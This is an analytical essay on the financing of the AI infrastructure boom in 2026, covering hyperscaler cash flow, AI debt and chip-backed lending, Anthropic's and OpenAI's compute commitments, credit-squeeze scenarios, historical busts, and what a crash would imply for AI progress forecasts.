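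Meta narrowly crossed a year early. Meta (2026) counts repayments on finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) as capital spending, and Epoch AI doesn't. It was still Meta's first negative quarter since it listed in 2012, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

Amazon accounts for most of the gap. It collects a lot of its cash in the fourth quarter, so 12-month figures are fairer to it than a single autumn quarter. Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the year to September, down from $1.2 billion for the year to March, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

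Oracle (2026) reports that its operating cash flow nearly tripled, to $23 billion. CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* reports that customers' prepayments covered $11.4 billion of Oracle's capital spending. These prepayments make Oracle's result look better than it otherwise would, and customers won't make them again for the same hardware.

Microsoft is the exception. IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元* (2026) puts its operating cash flow at $58 billion, the highest of the five. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* puts its capital spending at $45.2 billion, but that figure evidently includes leases, because free cash flow of $18.6 billion implies only $39.4 billion of cash spending. Some of that free cash flow is temporary, since Microsoft will have to pay for the delayed capacity in a later quarter.

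### Why profitable companies need outside money

In the quarter when their free cash flow was −$31.5 billion, the five companies reported combined net profits of about $98 billion. Both figures can be right because accountants spread the cost of hardware over its working life. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and expects to use them for five years, its cash falls by $10 billion now, but its profit falls by only $2 billion a year. A spending boom therefore takes years to show up fully in profits, and it continues to reduce them after the spending levels off.

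So far the companies have found much of the extra money by paying shareholders less. Murugaboopathy reports that they cut share buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. Alphabet and Meta bought back nothing. The cuts freed $68 billion for hardware, but the companies can't repeat them next year because almost nothing is left to cut except dividends and Microsoft's remaining buybacks.

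How much outside money they need in 2027 depends mostly on how fast spending grows. If the rest of 2026 matches the first nine months, spending for the year will total about $740 billion and cash flow about $720 billion. If both then grow at Epoch AI's rates, the gap between them would reach about $370 billion in 2027. If spending rises by only 37%, as the trillion-dollar forecast for the four biggest spenders implied, the gap would be about $130 billion.

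Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects these companies' free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029, as spending growth slows and operating cash flow rises. Matt Brill runs bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may own the companies' debt, so he isn't neutral. His 2027 figure is plausible, but he assumes that the spending boom will slow soon.

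The fund manager Vanguard expects much heavier borrowing. According to Barbuscia, a Bloomberg reporter, Vanguard thinks that hyperscalers could spend over $1 trillion on AI every year from 2027 to 2030 and that debt markets will fund most of it. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' operating cash flow of more than $700 billion a year, unless Vanguard also counts borrowing by their landlords.

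### Where the money comes from and who bears the loss

Ordinary bonds are the largest source of borrowed money. Someone who buys a Meta bond has a claim on the whole company, so Meta can pay the interest from advertising revenue even if the data centres earn nothing. The buyer loses money only if Meta can't pay, or if the buyer has to sell the bond after its price has fallen.

Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, count $109 billion of bonds issued by hyperscalers in 2025, up from $20 billion in 2024. About $90 billion of that came in the last four months of the year, and the companies issued another $152 billion by mid-May 2026. Most of these bonds run for at least five years, and one from Alphabet runs for 100, so the companies won't have to repay much of this money soon.

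Selling shares is safer for the company than borrowing, because it never has to repay the buyers. If the investment fails, shareholders lose money before lenders do, and even if it succeeds, the existing owners hold a smaller part of the company. Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares between June and August, and Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's sale.

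A hyperscaler can also use off-balance-sheet financing, which keeps the debt out of its accounts. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the usual arrangement. Investors set up a separate company to buy or build the data centre and put in some of the money as its owners. The company borrows the rest, largely from private-credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, with the rent used to pay the lenders, and it may guarantee part of the deal.

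Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, is the best-known case. Eufinger and Sakasai put all such deals by the five hyperscalers at roughly $65 billion. As long as Meta pays its rent, Hyperion's lenders get their money back even if AI disappoints. If a tenant in one of these deals stops paying, the separate company's owners lose money first, then its lenders. The tenant's loss depends on the lease and any guarantees it made.

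These deals make the hyperscalers' finances look stronger than they are. When a separate company builds the data centre, the construction cost doesn't count as the hyperscaler's capital spending, and the rent shows up only later, as a running cost. Chicago Booth reports that the rating agency S&P Global has found about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but that haven't started. The table above and the usual debt totals exclude these leases.

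Smaller cloud companies don't have advertising revenue to borrow against, so they often pledge their chips as collateral. Specialist compute providers have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, by Hepp's count. If the borrower stops paying, the lender takes the chips and sells them, as a bank would with a house. But faster chips replace the old ones every two or three years, and nobody knows how much a used one will sell for.

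龙's *甲骨文电话会*, an account of Oracle's September earnings call, reports that Oracle found customers for every chip whose rental contract ended that quarter, at 20% above the old price. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This offers lenders only limited reassurance, because Oracle was renting out chips during a shortage, with 97.9% of its stock in use, whereas a lender is most likely to have to sell when many borrowers are in trouble at once.

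### When the supplier backs the loan

Chipmakers have started to take on some of this risk. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of data-centre capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia chips, can't sell to anyone else. The agreement lasts until early 2032 and makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow.

A larger deal followed in June 2026, when the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The company bought chips and leased them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to make up a shortfall on $29 billion of the debt, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

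Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the whole $35 billion was outstanding, and the used chips sold for $15 billion. If the guaranteed lenders are repaid first, they would get the $15 billion and Broadcom would owe them the remaining $14 billion. The lenders without a guarantee would lose their entire $6 billion.

The guarantee let the main lenders charge little more than they would charge Broadcom itself. But Broadcom's ability to pay depends on selling AI chips, so it would probably be weakest when Anthropic and other customers stopped paying. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis, whose guarantees were also weakest in the conditions that triggered them.

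Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, while Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Some of Amazon's money therefore comes back to it as sales. The demand is still real, because Anthropic has paying customers of its own. But if those customers left, Amazon would lose future sales and part of the value of its stake at the same time.

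### Why the debt totals differ

Published totals for AI debt range from about $100 billion to over a trillion, mostly because they count different things:

| Amount | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $109 billion | 2025 | Bonds from the five hyperscalers | Eufinger and Sakasai |
| About $120 billion | 2025 | The same, in another count | Chicago Booth |
| About $220 billion | 2025 | AI-related dollar bonds from any company | Implied by CryptoPotato |
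| About $229 billion | 2026, to late November | Debt that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle issued, in all currencies | Brill |
| Over $410 billion | 2026, to August | Borrowing for data centres and other AI investment | Barbuscia |
| About $419 billion | 2026, to mid-October | AI-related dollar bonds from any company | CryptoPotato |
| About $1.07 trillion | Outstanding in 2026 | AI infrastructure debt of all kinds | Chicago Booth |

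Most rows show new borrowing in a given period, but the last shows everything that borrowers still owe. That total combines about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project loans, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of securities backed by infrastructure income and the $35 billion of loans against chips. The private credit figure is Hepp's estimate, because no public record covers that market. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count many bonds twice.

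By any of these measures, borrowing in 2026 is running at roughly twice the 2025 level. The hyperscalers have also borrowed more than they needed to cover their cash-flow gap. In the third quarter alone, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt and Alphabet raised $29 billion, together more than twice the gap for all five companies. Some of that money went to dividends and investments in other companies, and some was probably set aside for next year's hardware.

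Hepp estimates that lenders would permanently lose $60–140 billion, or 6–13% of what they are owed, if AI debt went badly wrong. He expects those losses to fall first on private-credit funds and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, rather than on banks. The estimate comes from a stress test with assumed losses, and other researchers would struggle to check it because so much of this lending is private.

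### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

The hyperscalers could stop building now and still be very profitable. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to support them. They rent most of their computing power, and they can pay for it only if their revenue keeps growing or investors keep investing.

Anthropic is closer to covering its costs from revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), citing the company's 2 November filing, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was much larger, at $23.29 billion, mostly because the notes that investors can turn into shares rose in accounting value, which did not require Anthropic to spend any money.

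The operating loss came partly from demand outgrowing the computing power Anthropic had booked. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), but customers wanted more, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Strong demand can cause a loss when a company has too little long-term capacity, which helps explain why Anthropic has committed so much money so far ahead.

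Those promises came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The largest are about $161 billion of equipment leases involving Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic also plans to spend $125–150 billion on Google's chips and over $20 billion with AMD, but excludes both from the total because the deals have no fixed dollar amount.

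Anthropic looks able to afford the $70 billion due over the next year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering and sold another $26 billion of shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Excluding about $2 billion of the public sale that went to its founders, the total is about $237 billion before fees and later spending, more than three times the amount due.

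The later years are much harder to judge. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at that rate. If the $825 billion due after the first year were spread evenly over the next nine, Anthropic would owe $92 billion a year, which it could pay after fairly modest growth. Spread over five years, the bill would be $165 billion a year, about twice its current revenue, before any staff costs. The total has also kept rising. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) puts it at $900.9 billion and notes that the buyers in the private sale included Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which sell to Anthropic.

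Even a large contract can be easy to cancel. Anthropic's deal to rent the Colossus data centres, which now belong to SpaceX, runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, as capefearadvisors found in SpaceX's prospectus. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but gives much less protection to lenders who relied on the contract.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its operating loss grew too, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore had about $2.09 of costs for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.03 at Anthropic. (The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past,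 so the comparison is rough.)

OpenAI's revenue growth then seems to have stalled. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile blog post that relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan for the quarter. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027. To meet that forecast, its revenue that year would have to average more than twice the November rate.

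The Journal puts OpenAI's computing bill at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. If that covers the four years from 2027, it averages nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times current revenue. The plan has changed a lot: Altman earlier spoke of a $1.4 trillion commitment for 30 gigawatts of capacity, and in February the target was $600 billion through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). These figures don't all cover the same period and are partly plans, so they aren't directly comparable with the contracts in Anthropic's filing.

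OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027 and is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By mid-November it had raised only the first $11 billion of that round, which is about as much as its operating loss in one quarter.

The hyperscalers' finances also depend on these promises. Cloud companies count developers' commitments to buy computing power as backlog, meaning future sales, and lenders treat this backlog as evidence that the companies can repay them. Google Cloud's backlog was $561 billion in October, and Anthropic's $121 billion commitment would be more than a fifth of it if Google counts the whole amount. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion, more than seven times the revenue it expects this financial year. Lenders to profitable cloud companies are therefore also relying indirectly on the growth of a few AI developers.

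### What borrowing costs in late 2026

A company's bond pays the same interest as a safe government bond plus a spread, which is the extra interest investors want for the risk of lending to a company. Rating agencies call the safer companies investment grade and the riskier ones speculative grade, or junk.

Brill reports that at the end of November, US investment-grade bonds yielded on average less than 0.8 percentage points more than government bonds. This spread is at most slightly worrying, and the large volume of AI bonds hasn't raised it much. But total yields, which include the government bond yield, were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade. Borrowing is therefore fairly expensive for everyone, mainly because government bonds pay more than they used to.

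Data-centre projects pay much more to borrow than ordinary companies with similar ratings. In August, QTS, a data-centre owner, sold $3.9 billion of investment-grade bonds for a site in Georgia tied to Microsoft, yielding about 7.23%. BlackRock paid 7.53% on similar bonds for a Texas project in July. Those yields are higher than those on many middle-tier junk bonds, Barbuscia reports, and in both cases the banks had to bring in junk-bond investors to sell the debt. There are limited buyers of that kind, since the American junk-bond market is less than a fifth the size of the investment-grade one.

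Much of the extra cost seems to come from the amount of debt on offer. A Barclays analyst told Barbuscia that investors want to be paid more because they don't know how much more borrowing is coming. Brill notes that investors also now prefer finished data centres to ones under construction, and want faster repayment and stronger leases.

Higher interest rates alone add little to the cost of compute. If a developer borrowed the whole $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site, each extra percentage point of interest would add $380 million a year, or about 4.5% of the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost. A rise in interest from 5% to 7.5% would add about 11% to that yearly cost. If chips keep improving at their recent pace, they would offset that increase in a few months.

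The increase matters more to companies with weak finances. S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating in July, when The Next Web described it as one notch above junk. By the end of October, Oracle had promised to raise no more than $20 billion in further AI financing through its 2030 financial year, CNA reports. Morgan Stanley strategists expect higher borrowing costs to restrain lower-rated companies most, because those companies can't wait years for the hardware to pay off.

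## What would a credit squeeze or a market crash do to AI progress?

Higher interest rates would probably slow AI a little, because companies could still get their chips at a somewhat higher total cost. If lenders refused to lend, a lot of construction could stop. Companies that couldn't borrow could buy only as many chips as their own cash allowed, which for some AI companies is very few.

### When borrowing gets more expensive

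Suppose a company borrows $40 billion for a data centre and spends $30 billion of it on chips, which it expects to use for five years. The chips then lose $6 billion in value each year, which accountants call depreciation. If the interest rate rises by 1.5 percentage points, the company pays another $600 million a year, a tenth of the depreciation. If the chips last only four years, depreciation rises by $1.5 billion a year, two and a half times the extra interest.

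A rise of 1.5 points would be large but not extraordinary. *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, Bloomberg, October 2026) puts the average yield on US corporate bonds at 5.97%, up about 1.2 points during the year. In the decade to 2025, highly rated companies tended to sell fewer bonds when yields rose, which gave investors less new debt to absorb and helped to stop yields from rising further.

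Bond yields and corporate borrowing both rose in 2026. By early October companies had sold $1.69 trillion of US corporate bonds, about 30% more than a year earlier. AI companies kept borrowing while others held back. In one October week, American companies sold only $11.4 billion of bonds, though dealers had expected at least $25 billion. SpaceX was in talks to borrow $40 billion for Nvidia chips, the same amount as in the example above.

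Strategists at the hedge fund Sona Asset Management think that even if spreads widened by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, hyperscalers would mostly respond by borrowing for shorter periods. Their view covers only a moderate rise in spreads and the strongest borrowers. Shorter loans also carry a risk, because the company has to refinance them sooner. A company with $40 billion of debt has to refinance $4 billion a year if repayments are spread evenly over ten years, but $10 billion a year if they are spread over four, and credit may be tight in one of those years.

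### Who could still borrow in autumn 2026

Soon after Vossos's report, investors rapidly lost confidence in CoreWeave, which has $72 billion of liabilities and operates 51 data centres. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that its bond price crashed and that investors put the chance of default above 60%. CoreWeave rents space in buildings for 15 years or more, fills it with chips and rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so it still owes rent if a customer leaves.

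CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar, which pushed their yield close to 15%, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*. (Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the same day that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, which is hard to reconcile with that yield.) At 15% instead of 6%, the $40 billion loan in the example would cost an extra $3.6 billion a year, more than half the chips' depreciation. Very few data centres could earn that back, so for most of them credit would be effectively unavailable.

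Meta and Alphabet, meanwhile, paid only modestly more interest on their recent debt. SpaceX's loan also went through, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk expects most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to fail or merge. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with them, but the bond prices are mostly consistent with his view.

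Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi because junk-bond investors weren't ready to lend for longer. Worldwide AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). A few huge deals can distort any single month's total, so that drop may exaggerate the change. Even so, by late 2026 weaker AI borrowers faced a credit squeeze, while stronger ones faced nothing close to it.

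### How a squeeze could stop construction

A wider squeeze would most likely start with disappointing revenue. Mint reports that the consultancy Gartner estimates data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion. Such forecasts are uncertain when Anthropic's revenue can grow 47% in a quarter, but even a much smaller shortfall would leave some owners unable to repay their debts.

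Their lenders would then check what the chips were worth. The rental price of an H100 fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Feeley cites. Suppose a lender lent $24 billion against $30 billion of chips, to be repaid in equal instalments over five years, and the chips' resale value fell as fast as that rental price. After two years the borrower would owe $14.4 billion and the chips would be worth $12.9 billion. If the whole loan were instead due at the end, the borrower would still owe $24 billion, nearly twice what the chips would fetch.

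None of this matters while a tenant is paying and a new lender will replace the old one. Oracle recently rented out four-year-old chips at higher prices, which shows that old hardware can even gain value in a shortage. But chips lose value fastest when demand is weak, which is also when tenants leave and lenders become cautious. A borrower that planned to refinance may then be unable to find a lender.

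Separately financed projects would probably stop first, because each depends on its own lenders and tenants. In its March analysis of these deals, the BIS identified three ways trouble could spread: a project's separate company might fail to refinance, private-credit funds might cut lending at the same time, or a guarantor might suddenly have to pay. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, adds that these projects combine loans, insurance policies and payments tied to construction milestones. If one of these fails, the other backers and the insurers can face losses.

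A project can get into this kind of trouble even if demand for AI is strong. Mint reports that about $18 billion of loans for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data centre in New Mexico, came under stress after delays to power permits. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* puts the usual wait for a connection to the American grid at 24 to 72 months. A finished site earns nothing until it has power. If a company had borrowed $38 billion at 7% for a one-gigawatt site and already installed $21 billion of chips, a year's wait would cost it about $2.7 billion in interest and $4.2 billion in depreciation.

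The losses would then reach the suppliers. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its June annual report, warns that the engineering and construction firms that build data centres have fairly weak finances and would suffer if hyperscalers cut spending. Chipmakers would lose sales, and those that own shares in their customers or guarantee their customers' loans would also lose money on those shares or guarantees. By October Broadcom was gathering $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and others, according to Vossos. The BIS also sees a risk that some borrowers have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, which the lenders would discover only when they tried to seize it.

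The chain of events could stop early if a hyperscaler with spare cash took over a half-finished site, or if a supplier gave a customer more time to pay. It is much more likely to continue to the end if hyperscalers cut their own budgets at the same time, since they are the main tenants and buyers.

### The central banks' warnings and the lenders' reply

Companies might overbuild even if each one behaves sensibly. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each extra data centre improves its owner's chance of winning, partly by reducing its rivals' chances, and the owner has no reason to take their loss into account.

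In a textbook version, five companies compete for a prize worth $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each does best by spending $160 billion, so together they spend $800 billion. If the prize turns out to be worth only $700 billion, the group loses $100 billion even if no lender panics.

The paper's own model, which uses company accounts and disclosed deals, estimates that AI companies are investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times if demand responds less to price. The race also encourages companies to borrow and commit early, which makes a bust more likely. Since AI hardware has few other uses, many owners selling at once would push its price down. These estimates assume that a few winners take most of the market. If several companies end up sharing it, the race gives them less reason to overbuild.

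The BIS's public warnings grew stronger during 2026. Early in the year, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) said the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". By June the BIS was warning that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back suddenly and lead to a "protracted investment bust". In September Frank Smets, its head of economic analysis, saw "growing signs of vulnerability" but "no signs of stress" overall, according to The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability*.

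In December 2025 the Bank of England also called share prices the most stretched since the 2008 crisis, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has compared AI valuations to those of the dot-com years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Bańka AI może prowadzić do globalnego kryzysu finansowego*, a Polish news report. But central banks warn about debt and share prices fairly often, so their warnings are better evidence about what a crash would do than about when one will happen.

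Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms "risk bankruptcy" unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. That seems too strong for the next year or two, because these companies can stop building and live on their older businesses. But they would risk bankruptcy if they kept doubling their spending and the profits never came.

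Brill, the Invesco bond manager, is more optimistic. If the hyperscalers' free cash flow bottoms out in 2027 and recovers by 2029, as he forecasts, their need to borrow could start to fall in 2028. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion. The debt looks easy to afford on that measure, but it leaves out depreciation, which is the main cost of owning chips.

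Brill is holding cash back because he expects the bonds to get cheaper, so he isn't simply promoting debt that Invesco may hold. He and the BIS may both be right, because he is describing the hyperscalers, while much of the BIS's concern is about contractors, neoclouds and AI developers. If so, the most likely bad outcome is a wave of failures among weaker companies in 2027 or 2028, while the strongest ones keep building.

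### What earlier busts left behind

The closest precedent is the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for traffic that arrived much later than they expected. When the money ran out, American telecoms companies cut capital spending roughly in half by 2003, and it stayed well below its peak for the rest of the decade. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% and took until 2015 to regain its old high.

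Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash. The fibre was already in the ground, and *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how newcomers bought it very cheaply. The crash therefore ruined many of the investors but didn't hold back the internet much, even though investment took more than a decade to recover.

AI funding has collapsed before, in periods known as "AI winters". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI had failed to deliver on its promises, and the government then cut off most funding for the field. The American military's research agency also cut back. Money returned in the early 1980s, when companies became excited about "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. That boom collapsed around 1987, along with the market for the specialised computers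 that ran the programs.

Reliable figures for how far funding fell during the AI winters are hard to find. The first winter lasted well under a decade, and the second lasted into the 1990s. Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, attracted very large investments only after 2012. By then, almost none of the older hardware was worth keeping, but the ideas, including the training method that modern networks still use, had survived in published papers and a few university groups.

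Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US output, compared with peaks of 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. A bust could therefore damage the wider economy more than the one in 2000 did. The BIS notes that the canal, railway, electrification and dot-com booms all followed real technological breakthroughs and all ended in recessions.

AI chips would survive a long slump much less well than fibre. According to *Why AI CapEx Could Become ‘Money Down the Toilet’* (Phillips, 2026), an AI chip lasts three to five years and fibre lasts 20 to 30. After a five-year slump, fibre with a 25-year life would have 80% of that life left, while a chip from the last months of the boom would be near the end of its life. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the same point, and adds that newcomers with cheap three-year-old chips couldn't compete with large companies that can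 afford new ones.

The rest of the site lasts longer than the chips. Feeley expects most of the value left after a wave of bankruptcies to be in sites with working power connections. These sites also take the longest to build. A company that bought one after a crash would need only new chips, which arrive much sooner than a building and a power supply. The recovery would take longer if chipmakers had closed production lines or put off building new ones.

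Machines can also keep running after their owner goes bankrupt. Someone who bought a large site for almost nothing would operate it as long as it earned more than its running costs, which are only about a tenth of the full yearly cost. So a crash would destroy far more wealth than computing power in its first year or two. Computing power would fall later, as the chips aged and nobody replaced them.

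### How long would existing orders keep compute growing?

Todd argues that past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in compute. If companies cut their spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money.

Suppose a developer's compute normally grows 2.5 times a year. It stops ordering today, but the next 18 months of deliveries are already on the way. What happens next depends on whether those deliveries have secure funding:

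| Compute, if today's amount is 100 | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Orders stop, but everything on the way arrives | 250 | 395 | 395 |
| Orders stop, and a third of what is on the way never arrives | 200 | 297 | 297 |

In the middle row, which shows Todd's argument at its strongest, the crash has no effect on compute for a year and a half. In the bottom row, the shortfall appears almost at once because some lenders stop paying for sites they had agreed to fund. Todd grants that this problem has grown. When he first made the argument, the hyperscalers spent much less relative to their revenue, so they could have kept building through a fall in share prices, but much more of the money is now borrowed.

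Zvi Mowshowitz also expects a crash to have "at most modest effects" on when superintelligence arrives. In *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, from October 2025, he estimated about a 25% chance of a 20% fall in the Nasdaq lasting six months within the next few years. He thought most such falls would slow progress only slightly. He argued that developers were scrambling for every chip they could get, and that old chips stay useful until they cost more to run than they earn, which would happen only if supply far exceeded demand. But he wrote this before most of the borrowing of 2026, and a fall in share prices is milder than a refusal to lend.

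Critics of Mowshowitz and Todd argue that AI depends on investment more than earlier technologies did. One reader asked Mowshowitz how a crisis could have only modest effects when developers need huge sums to build data centres and to pay experts to produce training data. Another replied to Todd at more length that AI improves because compute and the number of researchers both grow exponentially, and that both need exponentially growing investment. By contrast, Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a crash would hardly have affected the iPhone.

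The critics are right that AI is unusually exposed, and the hyperscalers' negative free cash flow makes their case stronger than it was in 2025. But as Todd argues, existing orders still limit how bad things could get. The reader who brought up the iPhone had worried about a spiral in which less investment would produce weaker AI, which would attract still less investment, but thought this less likely after Todd's reply.

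A comment in a LessWrong discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, projects that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of those in use when it was written. It estimates that a bust might reduce that to as little as a third, which would still be an increase of roughly 70 to 130 times. These figures are one person's rough guess.

The leading developers might also lose less than the industry as a whole. In a crash, chips get cheaper and companies with cash can buy them. Microsoft and Anthropic could probably do so, but OpenAI would be in much more trouble because of its heavy losses. A crash in 2027 could leave fewer companies at the frontier, each with a larger share of the world's chips.

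### Would governments step in?

If AI debts threatened the financial system, the US Federal Reserve would probably inject huge amounts of cash, as it did after 2008. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, expects this, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Such a rescue would help sound companies borrow again, but empty data centres would still lack tenants.

It would also be harder to carry out than in 2008. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, points to record government debt, a weaker dollar and political pressure on the Federal Reserve. Inflation is another obstacle, because a central bank that is fighting it can't cut rates freely to save lenders. The BIS reports that after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 raised energy prices, investors came to expect several central banks, including the Federal Reserve, to raise interest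 rates.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI developers would respond to a crash by seeking defence and national security work. The paper also argues that language models had reached a plateau. A year of rapid progress has since disproved that claim, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The four contracts total at most $800 million, which the five hyperscalers now spend on capital projects in about eight hours.

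Defence contracts could keep a developer's research going, but they would have to be hundreds of times larger to replace private investment. Loan guarantees would cost the government less, since it pays nothing until a borrower defaults. A government that feared falling behind a rival might well offer guarantees to a few developers and let the neoclouds fail.

Chinese AI companies draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, according to Chatham House, so a panic on Wall Street would affect them less than American ones. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Chinese policy concentrates on using AI in factories, logistics and public services rather than on frontier models for their own sake. State money would therefore protect the spread of AI in China more reliably than any Chinese attempt at superintelligence.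 The risk of falling behind could change both Chinese and American policy.

Government money isn't always steadier than private money, either. In the AI winter of the 1970s, governments were the investors who lost patience.

### A crash as a cause of delay and as evidence

After a crash, people would probably expect superintelligence later, for either of two reasons. The crash might have deprived developers of chips they would have used well. Or investors might have left because AI had stopped improving, in which case superintelligence was already further away than people thought.

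One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a complete bailout would restore the timeline forecast before the crash. Suppose forecasters expected superintelligence in 2032 and, after a crash, expect it in 2036. If the only problem was a shortage of credit, replacing the money would bring the date back to about 2032. If models had stopped improving, the money would buy more data centres but the date would stay near 2036, because the stalled progress would have caused both the crash and the delay. The telecoms crash was mostly a failure of finance, while the AI winters were more a failure of the technology, which couldn't yet do what its promoters had promised.

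How far a crash should change a forecast depends on how much likelier it was if superintelligence is distant. In odds, the rule is:

odds of "soon" after the crash = odds before × P(crash if soon) / P(crash if distant)

Someone might think superintelligence is equally likely to be close or distant, and that a crash has a 20% chance if it is close and a 40% chance if it is distant. After a crash, the probability that it is close falls from 50% to 33%. If a jump in government bond yields caused the crash, and that jump was equally likely either way, the probability should stay at 50%. The crash would then affect the forecast only through the delay from lost compute.

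It is hard to tell from share prices alone which kind of crash is happening. In January 2025 AI shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model, though Mowshowitz argues that the news should, if anything, have raised them. The Standard reports that they fell sharply again in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies warned that development had to slow down to prevent threats to humanity. People who sold because of that warning weren't betting that powerful AI was far off.

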